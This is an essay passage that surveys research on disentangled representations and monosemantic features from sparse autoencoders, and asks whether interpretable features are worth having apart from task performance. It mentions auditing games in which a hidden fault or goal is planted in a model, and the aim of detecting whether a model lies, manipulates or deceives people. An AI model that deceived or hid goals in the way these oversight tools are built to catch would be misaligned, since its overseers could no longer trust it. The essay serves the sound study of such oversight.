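# The value of separated, interpretable features apart from task performance

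## What separated features are and what they could be good for

A separated feature is a part of a machine-learning model's internal state that stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as the colour of an object in a picture or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a text. Researchers pursued such features in the 2010s, mostly in models of images, and called the goal disentanglement. They did so again in the 2020s, mostly in language models, and called it monosemanticity. Both times they hoped that separated features would make models easier to understand. In the 2010s many also expected the features to help models learn from fewer examples and generalise better, but those gains have mostly been weak or absent. Whether the features are still worth having depends on what they are and what kind of value one has in mind.

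### Disentangled codes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The activations an input produces are the model's representation of that input, or its code. A code of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, with each number as one coordinate. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of coordinates.

Factors of variation are the properties along which data differ. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives the example of an image, in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials all act together. No single pixel encodes the shape or the light. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own coordinate or group of coordinates, so a change in the light changes only the coordinates for light.

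In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) call a learned code f̂(x) disentangled if f̂(x) = D P f(x). Here f(x) is the list of true factors of an input x, P is a matrix that only reorders the factors, and D is a matrix that only rescales them. So the code may list size before colour and measure size in other units, but it may not blend the two. If f̂(x) = L f(x) for an invertible matrix L that blends the factors, the code is linearly entangled, though every factor can still be recovered by inverting L.

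Other definitions are looser, and as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, pointed out, the field never settled on one. Some scores check that each coordinate carries only one factor, others that each factor sits in only one coordinate, and a code can pass one check and fail the other. (They also proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about the model and the data.)

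### The same information in a rotated code

Take a code with two coordinates, colour c (0 for blue, 2 for red) and size s (0 for small, 2 for large). Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

| Object | c | s | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small red | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| large blue | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| large red | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
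| small blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small red object and the large blue one both have u = 1.41, so a person who sees only that value can't tell whether the object is small and red or large and blue. The coordinate v is also ambiguous, since it is 0 for both the large red object and the small blue one.

A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, works equally well on the rotated code. To pick out red objects in the original code, it tests whether c > 1. Since c = (u + v)/√2, the test u + v > √2 gives the same answer for every object in the rotated code. The same substitution works for any invertible linear mixing of any number of factors. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, gives the same predictions from a disentangled code as from a linearly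 entangled one. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, made a similar point by rotating a code for the angle of a face, the brightness of its skin and the length of its hair. A decoder could rebuild the image just as well from the rotated numbers, but each number now mixed all three properties.

Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) sets two goals for a learned code. A simple transformation, such as a linear one, should be enough to predict the factors, and ideally it should depend on only a few elements of the code. After the code is rotated, a linear transformation can still predict the factors equally well, but it no longer depends on only a few elements. A benchmark that measures only the accuracy of a linear classifier doesn't detect this loss.

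However, some learners favour rules that use few inputs, and these can do better on the unrotated code. A decision tree, for example, splits the data on one coordinate at a time. It needs one split on c to find the red objects in the table, but two on the rotated code (u > 2, and for the rest v > 1). If the objects are spread evenly over all colours and sizes, the boundary in the rotated code is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of splits.

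An L1 penalty has a similar effect. It adds the sum of the absolute weights to the quantity that fitting minimises. The rule for red has weights (1, 0) on the original code, which sum to 1, and (0.71, 0.71) on the rotated code, which sum to 1.41, so the penalty for the same rule is larger after rotation. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in both cases, so rotation doesn't change it.

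The gap can be large when there are many factors. According to *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023), the number of examples that L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, while for any rotation-invariant method it grows at least linearly in the worst case. But the conditions for this advantage are narrow. In simulations by Lachapelle and colleagues, it appeared when 5 per cent of the factors mattered and examples were very scarce, and it disappeared as the number of examples grew. Locatello and colleagues saw some benefit for boosted decision trees trained on 100 examples, mainly on one of their eight data sets.

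### Superposition and monosemantic features

Turning the rotated code back by 45 degrees repairs it completely. Language models seem to have a problem that no rotation can repair.

Readable features in a network often don't line up with single neurons, the obvious place to look for them. They have a reason to line up, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and so treats neurons differently from other directions. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic feature is a neuron or direction that responds to one recognisable thing.

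*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Three features in two dimensions show how this can work. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). When only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the code is (1, 0). We read off each feature by multiplying the code by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. The readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and keeps the correct one. When the first two features are both on at strength 1, the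 readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right features at half their strength. When all three are on at strength 1, the directions cancel and the code is (0, 0), the same as when no features are on.

Representing features as overlapping directions helps only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at the same time. Without high sparsity, interference between the directions cancels the benefit, as Cunningham and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

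A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons, because a rotation alone also produces polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons can also arise because they lower the loss. Suppose that each input contains one of four features A, B, C and D, that each feature predicts a different next word, and that the network has a single neuron which can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This was one reason they stopped trying to train language models to be monosemantic and instead extracted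 features after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. It takes the activations x of one layer, a vector of D numbers, and uses F features, where F is usually much larger than D. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version. An encoder computes how strongly each feature i is on:

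fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

A decoder then adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts wᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to make this loss small on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which measures how poorly the sum x̂ reconstructs the activations. The other term is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty on the feature strengths fᵢ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the code any sparser.

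Bricken and colleagues mostly studied a list of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active at each token (a word or piece of a word). Their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. The unexplained part matters for whether an SAE's account is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

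The loss has no term for readability. People, or another model, label a feature by looking at the texts that turn it on, and the hope is that simple labels will fit sparse features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks compute their outputs, doubt that sparsity is a good stand-in for interpretability. In one of their examples, one feature is for words that begin with "e" and another is for the word "elephant". Both should be on for "elephant", but the penalty is lower if only the "elephant" feature is on and the first feature covers only the remaining words that begin with "e". A person who trusts the label "begins with e" would then wrongly expect that feature to be on for "elephant".

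### Few factors against many features

Disentanglement and sparse feature extraction make different assumptions about the data. A disentangled code has a few coordinates, which researchers match to factors in the data. They know these factors in advance when they generate the images themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts a long list of features from an already trained model, and nobody has the correct list to compare it with. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition is a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. Disentanglement researchers tend to assume that a few important variables explain the data, but many rare features, each of little importance, may matter more in total.

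A disentangled code usually comes from the model's own training, so it could in principle make the model perform better or worse. An SAE doesn't change the model, so any performance gain would have to come from tools that people build on the SAE's features.

By 2026, research on disentanglement and research on monosemanticity largely shared a vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines disentanglement as converting polysemantic signals into monosemantic components, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) treats monosemanticity as a sign of reduced entanglement. Despite the shared vocabulary, evidence about one programme doesn't automatically apply to the other.

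### Three senses of "valuable apart from task performance"

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good set of features would let people monitor a model for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably, or show that it relied on a given property for a given output. Changing behaviour through features is a form of steering, which means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs.

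Researchers test these uses with prediction tasks and oversight tasks. A prediction task measures how often the output is right, on familiar or new data. An oversight task measures whether someone finds, explains or corrects a fault in a model. In an auditing game, for example, one team hides a fault or goal in a model and other teams try to find it. Prediction and oversight tasks are both downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability. In both, researchers compare the features with a baseline, a simpler method that a new one has to beat. The usual baseline is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

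The mildest version of the claim that separated features are valuable apart from task performance is that they are worth having even if they don't improve prediction. Suppose a model that should sort objects by size sorts them by colour instead. It may be equally accurate with the code (c, s), which separates colour and size, and with the code (u, v), which mixes them, but an inspector will probably spot the fault sooner by looking at c. Oversight tasks can test this. The negative results of Locatello and colleagues don't count against the claim, because they measured accuracy and the number of examples needed, and listed interpretability and fairness among the benefits they had not examined.

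A much stronger claim is that the features are worth having even if they beat no baseline on any downstream task, including auditing. A probe for colour also works on the rotated code, with weights (0.71, 0.71), and if it exposes the fault as quickly as the coordinate c does, a defender of the claim has to explain what c adds. One answer is that c could help with goals nobody can test yet. For these goals researchers have only proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Others reject the claim or nearly do. Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem no one else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight is real. In a 2026 position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues want to judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

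Understanding may also be worth seeking for its own sake, as a biologist may want to know how a cell works whether or not it leads to a drug. In that case, the description only needs to be faithful. Sharkey and colleagues see both scientific and engineering reasons for interpretability, but they define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, an insight that doesn't help anyone predict or do anything isn't understanding. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the field leaned too far towards basic understanding and that engineering applications would give better signals of progress. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that interpretability is more than analysis, because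 its best techniques tend to be ones that can improve models directly.

Much of the dispute over separated features depends on which of these claims is meant, because a result that refutes one can be irrelevant to another. If probes match SAEs in every auditing game, little remains of the mild claim except that SAEs are convenient for the inspector, but the case for seeking understanding for its own sake is unaffected. If an SAE's features turn out to misdescribe the model, that most weakens the case for using them to understand it, even where they still help an auditor find the fault.

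## The original case for disentanglement: better learning and better understanding together

The founders of the disentanglement programme expected the same kind of code to make learning easier and to reveal the structure of the world, though they wrote mostly about learning.

### What the founding texts promised

The oldest work that Locatello and colleagues cite in favour of disentanglement is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 paper on factorial codes. In a factorial code the coordinates are statistically independent, so the probability of a code is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates. If colour and size vary independently, the code (c, s) is factorial. The rotated code (u, v) isn't, because v depends on u. When u is 0 or 2.83, v must be 0, and when u is 1.41, v must be 1.41 or −1.41. Schmidhuber's training method, predictability minimisation, reduces such dependence. For each coordinate,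 a predictor learns to predict its value from the other coordinates, and the coding network learns to make the predictions fail.

A learner has less to estimate when the coordinates of a code are independent. Ten yes-or-no coordinates can form 1,024 codes. Describing how often each code occurs generally takes 1,023 probabilities, but only ten if the coordinates are independent.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent made a broader case in *Representation Learning*. The factors behind natural data tend to change independently, they argued, and only a few change from one moment to the next. Any one task depends on some of the factors, and other tasks depend on overlapping sets. A code that lists the factors separately could therefore serve many tasks, including tasks nobody had in mind when training it. This is why they preferred disentangling to invariance. A network that must recognise objects in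 any light can learn a code that ignores the light, but that code is useless for a later task in which the light matters. Since it is hard to know in advance which factors will matter, they advised separating as many as possible and discarding as little as is practical. As support they pointed to two transfer-learning contests in 2011, both won by methods that learn their own representations. (A win shows that the learned code was useful. It doesn't show that the code was disentangled.)

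In their review, they also link disentanglement to understanding, but they mean the machine's understanding. They wrote that an AI must understand the world, and can do so only if it learns to identify and disentangle the factors hidden in its raw input. A person reading the representation has almost no part in the argument. On their account, the ultimate objective of a representation is typically to learn a classifier or other predictor.

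A year later, in *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio wrote that if researchers could separate the factors, "we would have almost solved the learning problem". A new task would be easy because the learner could focus on the few relevant parts of the code. A model could also learn from a new observation by changing only the parts that involve the relevant factors.

Interpretability is more prominent in *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), from Google DeepMind. The abstract begins by calling an interpretable factorised representation, learned without supervision, an important precursor to AI that learns and reasons as humans do. This presents the representation both as something people can interpret and as a step towards a better learner.

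Their method modifies a variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. The program then draws a value for each coordinate from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the drawn values z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second, the KL term, penalizes the encoder's bell curves q(z|x) for differing from a fixed standard p(z), in which every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single coordinate, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that always has mean 0 and spread 1 adds no penalty and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with a definite value, such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8 to the KL term. With β = 1, as in an ordinary VAE, using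 that coordinate improves the objective if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 3.8, and with β = 4 it has to raise it by more than 15.

Locatello and colleagues explain that the average penalty is the sum of two quantities: the information the code carries about the image, and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the standard one. A larger β therefore limits how much the code can carry and pushes its coordinates towards independence. Researchers hoped that each coordinate would then specialise in one factor. Independence can't guarantee this, because rotating independent bell-curve coordinates gives another set of independent bell-curve coordinates. This is a simple case of the impossibility result that Locatello and colleagues proved.

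Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing β through a search using weakly labelled data or, where no labels exist, through visual inspection. Someone inspecting the results judges which setting separates the factors best. This is an informal test of readability, but they used it to tune the method, not to check whether readable codes are useful.

### One list of promises and one kind of score

The introduction to a 2020 paper by Locatello and colleagues collects the expected benefits of disentanglement from some fifteen earlier works. A disentangled code should hold all the information in the data in a compact and interpretable structure, independent of the task. It should help with learning from few labels and transferring to new tasks. It should also let people remove the influence of irrelevant factors, carry out interventions, and answer counterfactual questions, such as how an image would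 have looked if one factor had been different.

These promised benefits need different tests, and a representation could provide one without another. Locatello and colleagues tested one of them on a large scale.

| Promise | What a test would measure | Did Locatello and colleagues measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable structure | Whether people can read the code and use what they read | No |
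| Learning from few labels | Accuracy with 100 examples against accuracy with 10,000 | Yes |
| Transfer | Accuracy on a new task or in a new setting | No |
| Removing irrelevant factors | Whether predictions hold steady when such a factor changes | No |
| Interventions and counterfactuals | Whether changing one coordinate changes one property of the output | No |

Other groups had tested some of these promises one at a time. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) list earlier reports of better sample efficiency, lower sensitivity to irrelevant variables and better generalisation, all of which are gains in prediction. They add that in some cases it was unclear whether the gains came from disentanglement.

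The field had a family of scores that compare a code with the true factors, rather than a separate test for each promise. For the BetaVAE score, researchers hold one factor fixed, let the others vary at random, and train a classifier to tell from the codes which factor stayed fixed. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. The DCI Disentanglement score checks whether each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor and, like the other two, doesn't involve a person reading the code.

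Researchers usually inferred interpretability from a high disentanglement score, but the scores don't always agree with what a person sees. The inference is natural because if a coordinate depends only on wall colour, which people have a word for, a person should be able to read that coordinate. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on the same images of simple 3D scenes, with strips of pictures showing what each coordinate changes. To the eye, the two models separate the factors about equally well, and the second is arguably better. The first has the higher MIG score (0.66 against 0.33), while the second has the higher DCI score (0.94 against 0.77).

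### Did disentangled codes need fewer examples?

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight data sets. They froze each model and trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from its code, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples. They measured data efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. If disentangled codes are easier to learn from, this ratio should rise with the disentanglement score.

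Codes with higher disentanglement scores gave higher accuracy on some data sets, mainly variants of a set of simple 2D shapes, but on others, such as a set of car images, the link was weak or missing. The ratio of accuracy with 100 examples to accuracy with 10,000 is also easy to misread. A code that gives 50 per cent accuracy with either number of examples has a ratio of 1, while a much better code that goes from 76 to 95 per cent has a ratio of 0.8. Some models in the study had high ratios because their accuracy stayed poor with more examples.

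Locatello and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. Their models did not reliably disentangle anything. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Codes learned with labels might have done better. The task also only required recovering factors one at a time, which does not depend on how a code arranges them. The researchers expected a larger benefit on tasks where the arrangement matters.

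Van Steenkiste and colleagues had already tried such a task, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. The solver sees a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing and has to choose it from six candidates. In each puzzle one, two or three factors, such as object colour, stay constant along each row. The wrong candidates are deliberately close to the right one. The researchers made them by resampling the right answer's free factors and one of its fixed factors until the rule no longer held.

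They trained 360 VAE-type models on the individual pictures, then ten reasoning networks on each model's codes, 3,600 in all. Early in training, accuracy on the puzzles tracked the BetaVAE score and the similar FactorVAE score much more closely than it tracked reconstruction error, which measures how well the decoder can rebuild the picture. The link with MIG was weak. By the end of training, after 100,000 steps, accuracy was no longer strongly linked to any disentanglement score, and reconstruction error predicted it better. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with models that had some supervision and found the same pattern, with a benefit only at low sample sizes.

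Van Steenkiste and colleagues count 20,000 training steps as the few-sample regime, but each step used 32 new puzzles, so that amounts to 640,000 labelled puzzles. Even 1,000 steps take 32,000. The experiment shows that disentangled codes are associated with faster learning on a task that uses their structure, but not that they make such a task learnable from a handful of examples.

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) suspected that the cause was informativeness rather than disentanglement. They measured informativeness by how accurately a linear model can recover the true factors from the code. As in the example of colour and size, a linear model does equally well on a rotated code, so its accuracy reflects how accessible the information is, not whether each factor has its own coordinate. They also argued that van Steenkiste and colleagues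 had underestimated this accuracy and so made disentanglement look more important than it was.

Nai and colleagues trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 models with a method called BYOL. BYOL teaches a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image, but has no objective for separating the coordinates. For each code, they trained five reasoning networks of the earlier type (WReN) and five transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The table shows the average accuracy for the best code of each family and that code's score on MED, a measure of disentanglement suited to comparing codes of different sizes.

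| Data set and reasoning network | Best disentangling VAE | Its MED | Best BYOL | Its MED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3DShapes, WReN | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
| 3DShapes, transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
| Abstract dSprites, WReN | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
| Abstract dSprites, transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

On 3DShapes the differences in accuracy are smaller than the spread among the BYOL runs, so the results are best treated as a tie. Codes that score far lower on disentanglement still did at least as well, and their learning curves were about as steep.

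They then asked whether the more disentangled of two equally informative codes leads to higher puzzle accuracy. For each code, they found the five others closest to it in linear accuracy and subtracted their average disentanglement score from its own. A code with a score of 0.8 whose neighbours average 0.7 gets an adjusted score of 0.1. Among the VAEs, these adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle accuracy, and only in the first 2,000 or so steps.

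This is good evidence that the puzzles don't require disentangled codes, but weaker evidence that disentanglement contributed nothing. Among the VAEs, more disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, and the pressure to separate factors may be part of what made those factors easy to recover. If so, comparing only equally informative codes would remove a real benefit along with the spurious one. The BYOL results show that there are other ways to get an informative code, so disentanglement isn't necessary for this benefit, even if it does help.

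Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*. They compare codes for circles that vary in size and shade. In an aligned code, size and shade each have their own axis. In a rotated code, the two directions are at right angles but do not lie on the axes. In a skewed code, the directions lie nearer the axes but not at right angles, and the code cannot represent some combinations, such as the largest, lightest circles. Standard disentanglement scores rate the rotated code worst. Geyer and colleagues argue that the rotated code is as good as the aligned one for common tasks and that the skewed code is worse. Across six data sets and six kinds of model, their measure of how close the factors' directions are to right angles tracked downstream performance better than MIG or DCI.

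### Were two goals run together?

Disentanglement research arguably conflated two benefits, because it used the same score to judge whether a code helps a learner and whether people can read it. Some scores, including DCI, didn't cleanly measure even one property, because they come from training a predictor on the code. As van Steenkiste and colleagues noted, a correlation between such a score and later accuracy may reflect how easily the information can be extracted, regardless of how it is arranged. A score could thus rise because the factors were well separated or because they were easy to predict, and researchers could take either as progress on all the promised benefits.

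Researchers continued to judge representations by task performance. Geyer and colleagues hold that any measure of a representation's usefulness must correlate with performance on relevant downstream tasks, by which they mean prediction tasks. By that standard, the rotated code is as useful as the original, even though no single coordinate gives the size of a circle.

It is harder to show that researchers took a failure on prediction as a failure of the entire programme. Locatello and colleagues did not take it that way, and called interpretability a particularly promising use. Nai and colleagues limited their main claim to abstract visual reasoning, though they suggested that it could have significant implications for a range of tasks. Neither group's experiments provide evidence about readers. But most of the evidence for the programme had been about prediction, so little other support remained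 once that evidence weakened.

On the other hand, the goals of better learning and better understanding may belong together. Suppose the world consists of separable causes, such as light, shape and material. Each task then depends on a few causes, so a code that separates them should make tasks easier to learn. People have probably named the same causes. Bengio, Courville and Vincent suggest this in *Representation Learning*, where they say that humans named the classes they did because of statistical structure in the world, which their brains and culture discovered. If so, the features most useful to a learner are also those that people have words for, and one code should serve both goals. On this view, the founders had a coherent hypothesis that can be tested.

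So far, tests have gone against the claim that separated features improve learning, at least for the learners researchers tried. But those results don't show that the world lacks separable causes. A linear classifier can undo a rotation without difficulty, and a neural network with enough data can undo much more complicated mixing, so these learners gain little from separation. A person who reads a code one number at a time would have to undo the mixing in her head, and with ten mixed coordinates she probably can't. Separation could therefore help readers even if it does almost nothing for learners, but researchers in the disentanglement programme ran few of the experiments with people needed to find out.

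Joining the aims was therefore reasonable as a hypothesis. The mistake was to measure only one of them and let it speak for both.

### The motives for monosemanticity

Monosemanticity research, by contrast, began with understanding as its aim and no promise of better accuracy. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out the motives in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

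The main motive is safety. People would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate them. Ordinary machine-learning tests can't support such claims because they measure average performance on a given distribution of inputs, and the worry is about the worst case on inputs unlike those. Olah hopes that enumerating a complete set of features would give us a way to reason about everything the model might do, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Superposition prevents this because nobody can enumerate features hidden in overlapping directions. Olah also writes that neural networks are full of beautiful structure that would be worth investigating even if safety were less pressing.

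These aims require something different from the informativeness that Nai and colleagues found useful. Olah's example is a vision network with a layer just before the one that detects dog heads. The earlier layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe trained on that layer will therefore find a "dog detector", even though the layer may contain no such feature. The layer is an excellent input for predicting dogs, but it is misleading to say that it detects dog heads. A researcher who wants a code to be useful to a classifier can ignore this difference, but it matters to one who wants to know what the network computes.

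This programme also did not expect readable features to improve models. Bricken and colleagues extracted features after training partly because polysemantic neurons can lower the loss, and the uses they listed were about oversight.

Claims about better performance returned with the tools people hoped to build on the features. A monitor that looks for harmful requests has to work on requests unlike those in its training data. A probe that uses only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features seemed likely to manage this better than one trained on the raw activations, since it would have fewer accidental patterns to learn. This resembles Bengio's 2013 argument that a learner with separated factors can focus on the few that matter. It is also a claim about accuracy, so a simpler method can turn out to be more accurate than the sparse probe, and the prediction that sparse probes would generalise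 better failed.

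## The view that features must beat simpler methods on downstream tasks

Researchers have no correct list of a language model's features, so they can only check an SAE's list indirectly. If the features match something real in the model, someone should be able to use them to do some task better than people can without them.

### Illusory findings and unimportant ones

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wants findings about a network checked on downstream tasks because they can be illusory, or true but unimportant.

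His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture that purports to show which parts of an image mattered when a network classified it. For a photograph of a bird, the map may highlight the silhouette, the eye and the beak, which are the parts a person would probably use. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues made such maps for networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing about birds, but their maps looked just as convincing. Marks concludes that the maps were working as simple edge detectors, which nobody needs a theory of neural networks to build. (He adds that they may sometimes be useful. A colleague told him of researchers who noticed from the maps that some of their images had the label written inside the picture.)

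Comparison with a random network exposes this illusion, but researchers thought of that control only after people had believed the maps. Marks expects a similar delay whenever someone makes a new kind of claim. He argues that a practical task avoids this delay because an illusory insight should fail as soon as someone tries to use it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a check like the one for saliency maps to SAEs, comparing fully trained SAEs with versions partly frozen at random values. Classifiers that use five features do only 3 to 8 per cent worse with the frozen versions. A decent probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features.

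Unimportant findings are harder to catch because they pass every control. Marks imagines discovering that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vector for the phrase "tough luck" that is 1.00001 times as long as it should be because of a rare numerical error. The finding would be true but useless. Importance is also hard to judge when the goal is far away. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a truth serum, and real discoveries about the brain have presumably brought one closer, but as far as Marks knows, no drug developed so far works better than alcohol. He can't tell from the discoveries alone whether neuroscience is a few insights away from a truth serum or much further.

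One reader replied that elegance is a better guide, since information theory was elegant and proved useful far outside its original domain. Marks answered that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, and that if a framework still has no applications anywhere after a reasonable time, its elegance is a poor reason to expect one. He granted that once a framework has several applications, its elegance may be better evidence of broad usefulness than one more application.

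### A fair fight against baselines

Marks's rule is that researchers should demonstrate a downstream task on which their method beats methods that don't use interpretability, when every method has the same access and the same data. If someone uses a model's activations and some data about honesty to make the model more honest, the baselines should include telling the model to be honest, putting the honesty data in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on that data. The task can be a toy one, as long as the other methods can't already do it equally well.

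Features should be compared with the best existing baseline, which researchers may not know about. Marks and his colleagues wanted a classifier that relied only on profession, but profession and gender were perfectly correlated in their biographies. Their technique, SHIFT, finds the features that seem related to gender and switches them off while the classifier trains. They compared it with the only reasonable baseline they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He says he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

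He asks only that a method win a fair comparison, in which its rivals face the same restrictions. If a rival could collect new biographies that separate profession from gender, SHIFT would almost certainly lose. He thinks winning under the restrictions is most of what it takes to show that an insight is real. Whether the restricted problem will ever come up in practice is a separate question, and he thinks people can partly settle it by argument.

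Marks argues that if a method beats simpler ones on a downstream task, the insight behind it is less likely to be illusory or unimportant. The argument doesn't imply that a losing method has found nothing real, because a simpler method may already do that particular job perfectly. Marks asks more interpretability researchers, but not all of them, to attempt such demonstrations.

### From a check to a standard

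In 2023, Stephen Casper called for engineering applications as a signal of progress. He later blamed weak evaluation for slow progress towards practical tools. He also distinguished toy demonstrations from useful engineering, and useful engineering from work with a net benefit for safety.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the position paper mentioned earlier, propose a standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They grade it on two dimensions:

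- Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that the results "could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and exact instructions are at the top.
- Validation is how well anyone has tested that the action helps. At the bottom the action is an untested hypothesis, and at the top there is systematic evidence of a result that matters outside interpretability.

A method for editing facts in a model, published with measurements of the edits, is high on both concreteness and validation. A detailed proposal for checking scientific models before people trust them is concrete but not validated, because nobody has tried it.

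People who hold this view mainly object to what Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", which is comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also want to know whether a method works across models and leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and they want experiments with people when a method is meant to help people make decisions. The field does not yet meet these standards. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

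Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work without immediate uses is valuable. The claim that features must beat simpler methods is stronger, because it treats failing to do so as evidence against them. It needs a further premise, which researchers at Google DeepMind stated for SAEs: if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving people, they should make something new possible today.

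### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested this premise in 2025. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests unlike those in the training data.

They reasoned that a probe can learn three things from its training data: noise, which is specific to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data from the same source but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Noise matters little when there is enough data, so performance on unfamiliar data depends on how much the probe relies on spurious correlations.

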